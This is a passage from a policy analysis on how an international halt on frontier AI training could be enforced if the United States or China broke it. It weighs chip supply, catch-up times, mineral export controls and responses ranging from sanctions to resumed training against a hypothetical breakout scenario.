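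Scher and colleagues cite precedents for almost every article of their proposal. Their rules on intelligence gathering borrow from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and their dispute procedure comes from the Chemical Weapons Convention. They list the sanctions on Iran, Stuxnet, the strikes of June 2025 and the 1998 bombing of Iraq as precedents for the use of force. They cite the Security Council's 2006 sanctions on North Korea to show that a state can face penalties after it leaves a treaty. They add that a precedent shows only that governments can do something, not that it will work.

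The caution is justified. North Korea kept its bomb, and inspectors lost access after the attacks on Iraq and Iran. None of these countries was a great power, and none could have retaliated by destroying American cities, as China could.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe the closest precedents for confronting a great-power violator. The philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and in the early 1960s the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme. American leaders carried out neither attack, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964.

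## A major power leaves an AI agreement: testing each design

Suppose that the United States and China lead a binding halt on frontier training, on roughly the terms that Scher and colleagues drafted, including their limit of 10²⁴ operations for training a model. Two years later, one of the two governments breaks the halt:

- Month 0: It starts training a more capable model at a site it never declared. The site's chips match 100,000 Nvidia H100s, a 2022 processor that analysts use as a unit of compute.
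- Month 3: The other government's intelligence services notice.
- Month 4: The violator refuses an inspection, and the agreement's two-member council deadlocks.
- Month 6: The violator leaves the agreement and resumes training openly in its declared data centres. It claims that the other side cheated first, much as Russia alleged American noncompliance when it suspended New START, a case Finke describes.

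This scenario is invented, and nobody has tried to enforce such a halt, so the judgements on how each design would fare are inferences. They also depend heavily on which government breaks the agreement. The figures for chips, training times and trade come from published sources, though several are rough estimates.

### What the two governments have to work with

About 72 per cent of the AI compute added since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, including the chips China makes itself, according to *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of estimates by the research institute Epoch AI. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts the world's total at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, so the hidden site would hold about 0.6 per cent of that total.

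China's share includes many chips that the US government tried to keep out. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in about 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, roughly a third of China's compute. That implies a total of about 2 million. The smuggled amount could be anywhere from 290,000 to 1.6 million. If American investigators cannot narrow that range, inspectors would struggle to tell whether China had declared all its chips.

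In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) expect the search for undeclared chips to be the first part of enforcement to break down as violations require less compute. Analysts have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners, but hundreds of thousands or more have no known owner. Satellites reliably find sites that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for 10,000 H100s, but might miss smaller ones.

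The hidden site would need much more power. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives about 130 megawatts for 100,000 H100s, a load that could show up on a national grid. But the reactors on some aircraft carriers can generate up to a few hundred megawatts, so a government could power the site off the grid with similar reactors.

If each chip performs 10¹⁵ operations a second and training uses a third of that capacity, the site would pass the treaty's limit in about eight hours. By month 6 it would have done about 500 times the permitted computation. Even a 10-megawatt site would pass the limit in three and a half days.

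Epoch AI finds that frontier training runs have lengthened by about 40% a year since 2020 and will reach a practical limit of about nine months around 2027. If a run would take longer than that, a developer does better to wait for improved chips and algorithms. A government in a hurry could use more chips and finish sooner.

### How fast a follower catches up

Since 2023 the best Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months, according to Epoch AI. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reported that a US government test put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. Both figures describe the gap while the leader is still advancing.

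*Agreements Have a Clock*, by the economist Li Gan (2026), models a follower six months behind a leader that has stopped. In his example the follower needs twelve months to catch up, rather than six, because about 81 per cent of its initial progress comes from ideas spreading from the leader, and there is less to copy as the gap closes.

This interval shrinks during a halt. Gan assumes that chips accumulate during the pause and that total compute doubles every six months, so a follower that breaks out later advances faster. After two years, it needs only 5.74 months to catch up. If China were the violator, it would reach the frozen American frontier less than three months after American intelligence noticed.

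In Gan's model, deterring a secret advance takes more monitoring as the catch-up time shortens, and eventually the monitoring costs more than either country gains from cooperating. In his example this happens after 18.9 months, when the catch-up time falls to 6.89 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends cooperation to month 31.8, and doubling it rules out cooperation from the start. If both sides also commit to matching, verified safety research, cooperation lasts until month 25.5.

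These dates are illustrative and depend on assumed values for what each government gains and fears. The chip build-up may also be slower than Gan assumes, since Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of newly sold AI chips has been doubling every nine months. A treaty that capped chip production would slow the build-up much more, but better algorithms would still shorten the time a violator needs.

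### How long old chips would last

A state cut off from new chips would still have its old ones. Tom's Hardware reported a claim that data-centre chips last only one to three years, from a Google specialist whose identity it could not verify. The software engineer Sean Goedecke collected evidence that they last longer. Google says that some of its AI processors are still running at full load after eight years, and the head of Amazon's cloud business said in February 2026 that the business had never retired a server with A100s, which Nvidia launched in 2020. Goedecke also cites an anonymous report of a university cluster that lost less than 20 per cent of its chips in six years. If China's 2 million H100-equivalents failed at that rate, about 1.86 million would remain after two years.

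Companies often replace chips long before they fail. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) explains that a newer chip earns several times more from the same electricity, so the older one can become uneconomic to run. A government under embargo would have no newer chips to switch to and would care less about the electricity bill. Even on the pessimistic estimate, most chips would outlast a nine-month run. An embargo would therefore have little effect on the first model a violator trained and much more on later ones.

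### Chips against minerals

The United States can restrict China's supply of new chips because a few firms control production. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced AI chips, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory those chips need, and only the Dutch firm ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues that compute decides the contest and that TSMC falls within the American sphere of influence because it depends on equipment from the United States and its allies.

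China cannot yet replace this supply. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026, less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's 23 million. Much of that output relies on foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled, and the stockpile will probably run out this year. With only Chinese-made memory, Huawei's output could stay around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028.

China can restrict mineral exports. It produced 99 per cent of the world's gallium in 2024, according to Tom's Hardware's *China suspends ban on rare earth exports to the U.S*, and has about 70 per cent of rare-earth refining capacity, according to Exame's *China dá mais dois meses de trégua aos EUA* (2026). In December 2024, after the Biden administration widened its chip controls, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. It restricted seven rare earths the following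 April. In October 2025 it announced licensing rules for any product with Chinese rare earths making up at least 0.1 per cent of its value. Tom's Hardware's *China suspends rare-earth export control measures* reported that Trump responded by threatening a 100 per cent import duty and a ban on exports of critical software.

Trump and Xi settled the dispute in Busan at the end of October 2025. Each side suspended its newest measures and kept the older ones:

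| | Suspended or conceded | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| China | The October rules for a year; the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony for the United States; general licences for American users | Ordinary export licensing; a ban on exports for US military use |
| United States | The 100 per cent duty; the Affiliates Rule, which would have extended export controls to companies half-owned by blacklisted firms | The ban on selling Nvidia's newest Blackwell chips |

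The arrangement is still temporary. On 9 November 2026 China extended its suspension of the rare-earth controls only until 10 January, according to The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*. VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) reported that the gallium ban stays suspended until 27 January, that the wider trade truce also ends on 10 January, and that Washington had just announced plans for a 20 per cent tariff on Chinese goods.

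Washington also loosened its chip controls. According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that the United States had to resume Nvidia sales to China so that China would restart mineral shipments. On 8 December 2025 the administration announced plans to approve sales of Nvidia's H200, which Chris McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, called the most powerful AI chip ever approved for China. The minerals may not have been the only reason, since Nvidia's chief executive had argued that spreading American chips preserves the American advantage.

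Even so, the episode suggests that the United States would find it hard to maintain an embargo against China during a halt. The United States gave up part of its main means of pressure in a dispute mostly about trade. The truce also came about seven months after China's April restrictions, longer than the 5.74 months Gan's follower needs to catch up.

Chip controls also affect how stable the halt would be. Gan calculates that a follower with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and that deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. American controls therefore give Washington more time to respond to a Chinese breakout, but they make a halt harder for China to accept because they leave Beijing less able to respond to an American one.

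### What differs from a nuclear breakout

A state that rearmed under nuclear zero would have the only warheads, whereas both powers would keep their nuclear weapons under an AI halt. Those weapons would make it far more dangerous to attack the violator's data centres. They would also protect the other power while its AI was behind, because the violator would still face nuclear retaliation if it attacked. That protection would weaken if AI helped the violator find submarines or disable an enemy's communications.

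The second difference is that anyone who obtains a trained model can copy it, whereas building a bomb from a copied design still takes plutonium or enriched uranium. Copies would help the violator survive an attack on its data centres, but the other side might steal one and catch up in days. DW mentions accusations of intellectual property theft against Chinese developers. Ideas also spread quickly without theft. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. A secret military project would probably leak less than companies that sell access to their models, and the violator would have a strong reason to guard it.

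An early lead in AI may also grow if capable AI speeds up AI research. A state that is two weeks ahead with its first warhead, by contrast, is still about two weeks ahead when its rival finishes one. Gan models the AI speedup by assuming that research is ten times as productive at the end of the period he studies as at the beginning. At full speed, the first half of the progress takes about 15 months and the second half about 3, so a seven-month lead near the end would cover more than half of the total progress.

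Some evidence supports this. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI researchers' spending on AI coding agents has recently been doubling about every month. This shows that they rely on the tools much more, but it doesn't measure how much faster their research goes. The United States has also produced every frontier model since 2023.

The record so far better supports the opposite view. China's lag has ranged from four to fourteen months without a clear upward trend, and the recent American estimate of eight months is close to the average. According to DW, the lag has narrowed over the longer term from as much as five years to a few months. Leads within the United States are small too. In September 2026, OpenAI's best model scored 166 on Epoch's capability index and Anthropic's scored 164. All this happened while people still did much of the research and rivals could study each other's products, so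 it may not be a good guide to a secret project in which AI systems do most of the work.

### Running the designs

The table sets out how each design would work in the scenario.

| Design | Who decides | How long it takes | Who pays | What the violator can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security Council vote | Fifteen members, including the accused | Days to a vote, with no result | Almost nobody, since no measure follows | Cast a veto |
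| Automatic sanctions | A body that can issue a finding | Days to start, a year or more to hurt | The violator and its trading partners | Train on existing chips; withhold minerals, chips or markets |
| Guarantee or concert | The other powers | Weeks of consultation | The guarantor and its allies | Walk out; put pressure on the allies |
| Strikes or sabotage | One government | Hours to weeks, once it knows the site | Both countries, and others if the war turns nuclear | Retaliate; restart from a saved copy |
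| Resumed training | The injured government | Up to nine months for each run | Everyone, if the new systems prove uncontrollable | Add more chips |

**A Council vote** works only against weaker states, assuming both major powers keep their vetoes. In the scenario, the violator can veto action in both the Security Council and the agreement's own council. The injured government could get a public debate within days and perhaps a General Assembly resolution soon afterwards, but the training would continue. If a smaller state began training in secret, both powers might agree to punish it. They would be less likely to agree if the chips belonged to an American or Chinese company, or if the state was an important ally.

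**Automatic sanctions** also work only against weaker states. Suppose an independent panel could find a violation without either government's consent, and a chip embargo followed within days. If China were the violator, its hidden site would already have all the chips it needed. The embargo would slow its next few generations of models, but China could retaliate by restricting mineral exports long before that happened. Epoch estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States, so it would suffer more in a long dispute over chips.

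An embargo on the United States would be harder to organise. China has no advanced chips to withhold. Taiwan makes most of them, using memory that comes largely from South Korea and lithography machines from the Netherlands, and American companies depend on that supply as much as Chinese ones do. But these countries rely on American military protection and would be reluctant to join. Chinese controls on mineral exports could hurt American manufacturers without stopping a data centre that was already running.

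The judgement assumes that a violator can train a decisive model on chips it already has. Sanctions would be more effective if each new model needed a new generation of hardware. They might also work against a major power if its chips contained locks that several governments had to renew, an option that Scher and colleagues left out of their draft. Chips sold before the treaty would not have these locks, and a government planning to cheat would put those chips in the hidden site.

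**A guarantee** fails because it promises help after an attack, and the violator could gain a growing lead in weapons research or cyber operations without attacking anyone openly. This assumes that such a lead is valuable even without an open attack. For most countries, the likely guarantor would also be the United States or China, one of which has broken the agreement. A guarantee might still persuade a frightened ally not to start its own project, but it would not stop the violator's.

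**A concert** works only against weaker states. David Abecassis, who co-wrote the draft treaty, compares the agreement to a defensive military coalition of former rivals. His colleagues at MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that a coalition controlling advanced chips, factories and cloud services could deter states that stay outside. This is convincing for most countries, which could not build a frontier data centre without the coalition's chips. But if the United States left, the coalition would lose about seven-tenths of the compute added since 2022. The remaining members could ask Taiwan and the Netherlands to choose between Washington and the treaty, but they would probably choose Washington. This conclusion assumes that no group of remaining members could match the departing power's compute or its military protection.

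**Military action** works only against states without nuclear weapons. A strike could be quick if intelligence services knew where the site was. In the scenario they notice the project in month 3, but they might know only that chips and researchers had disappeared. After month 6 the violator would be using known data centres, which would be easy to hit. But the attacker would be bombing a nuclear-armed state that could bomb its data centres in return. The United States would have more to lose, since Stanford HAI counts 5,427 data centres there, more than ten times as many as in any other country. The judgement that military action would not work here assumes that neither government would risk nuclear war to prevent a lead that it might still close.

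Sabotage is more credible because the attacker can deny it and the victim can choose to ignore it. It could delay the violator by weeks, perhaps by months if it destroyed hardware. But developers regularly save copies of a model during training, so if one site were damaged, the violator would lose the work done since the last copy and the time needed to find other chips. Against the United States or China, sabotage could allow time for another response but would not be enough by itself.

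**Resumed training** is the only design that still works against a major power, though it works much better against China than against the United States. The injured government needs nobody's permission and already has the chips. Epoch AI notes that the leading AI companies do not use much of the world's AI compute, so a government could take over chips now used for other work.

As a rough calculation of how the first round might go, suppose the violator's run takes nine months on 100,000 H100-equivalents. The other government notices in month 3, spends two months gathering 300,000, and does the same amount of training in three more months. It finishes in month 8, a month before the violator. China could do this with about 15 per cent of its 2 million chips, and the United States with less than 3 per cent of its own. In practice, tripling the chips would not cut the time to exactly a third,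 and a follower would also have to make up its initial lag.

If the violator were China, the United States would start with better models and about seven times as much compute. Gan assumes that quadrupling research compute doubles the speed of progress, so American research would move about 2.7 times as fast as China's. China could expect to end up behind and under an embargo, with the halt over. That would be a strong deterrent if the United States noticed in time and had kept its researchers and data centres ready. Both conditions are assumptions, and the second could be expensive to meet during a long halt.

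If the United States were the violator, the same ratio would favour it. China could probably match the first secret run, or come close, but after month 6 it would face a rival with far more chips. Its best hope would be to copy American models or methods quickly enough to compensate, as its companies have partly done so far. If leads grow, copying would not be enough, and China would have to rely on sabotage and its nuclear weapons for protection. Resuming training is therefore an effective response to a US violation only if copying remains easy and leads remain short.

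Resuming training also ends the halt and exposes both governments again to the danger that led them to agree to it. Gan's main example uses the AI Futures Project's figure of a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe in an unrestrained race, and his lower case uses 25 per cent. Both figures are assumptions, and nobody knows the real probability. The higher a government thinks it is, the less willing it will be to resume training in response to a breach, and the less its rival will fear that response. Gan shows that a government will restart if recovering its position is worth the added cost and risk, and he assumes that it is.
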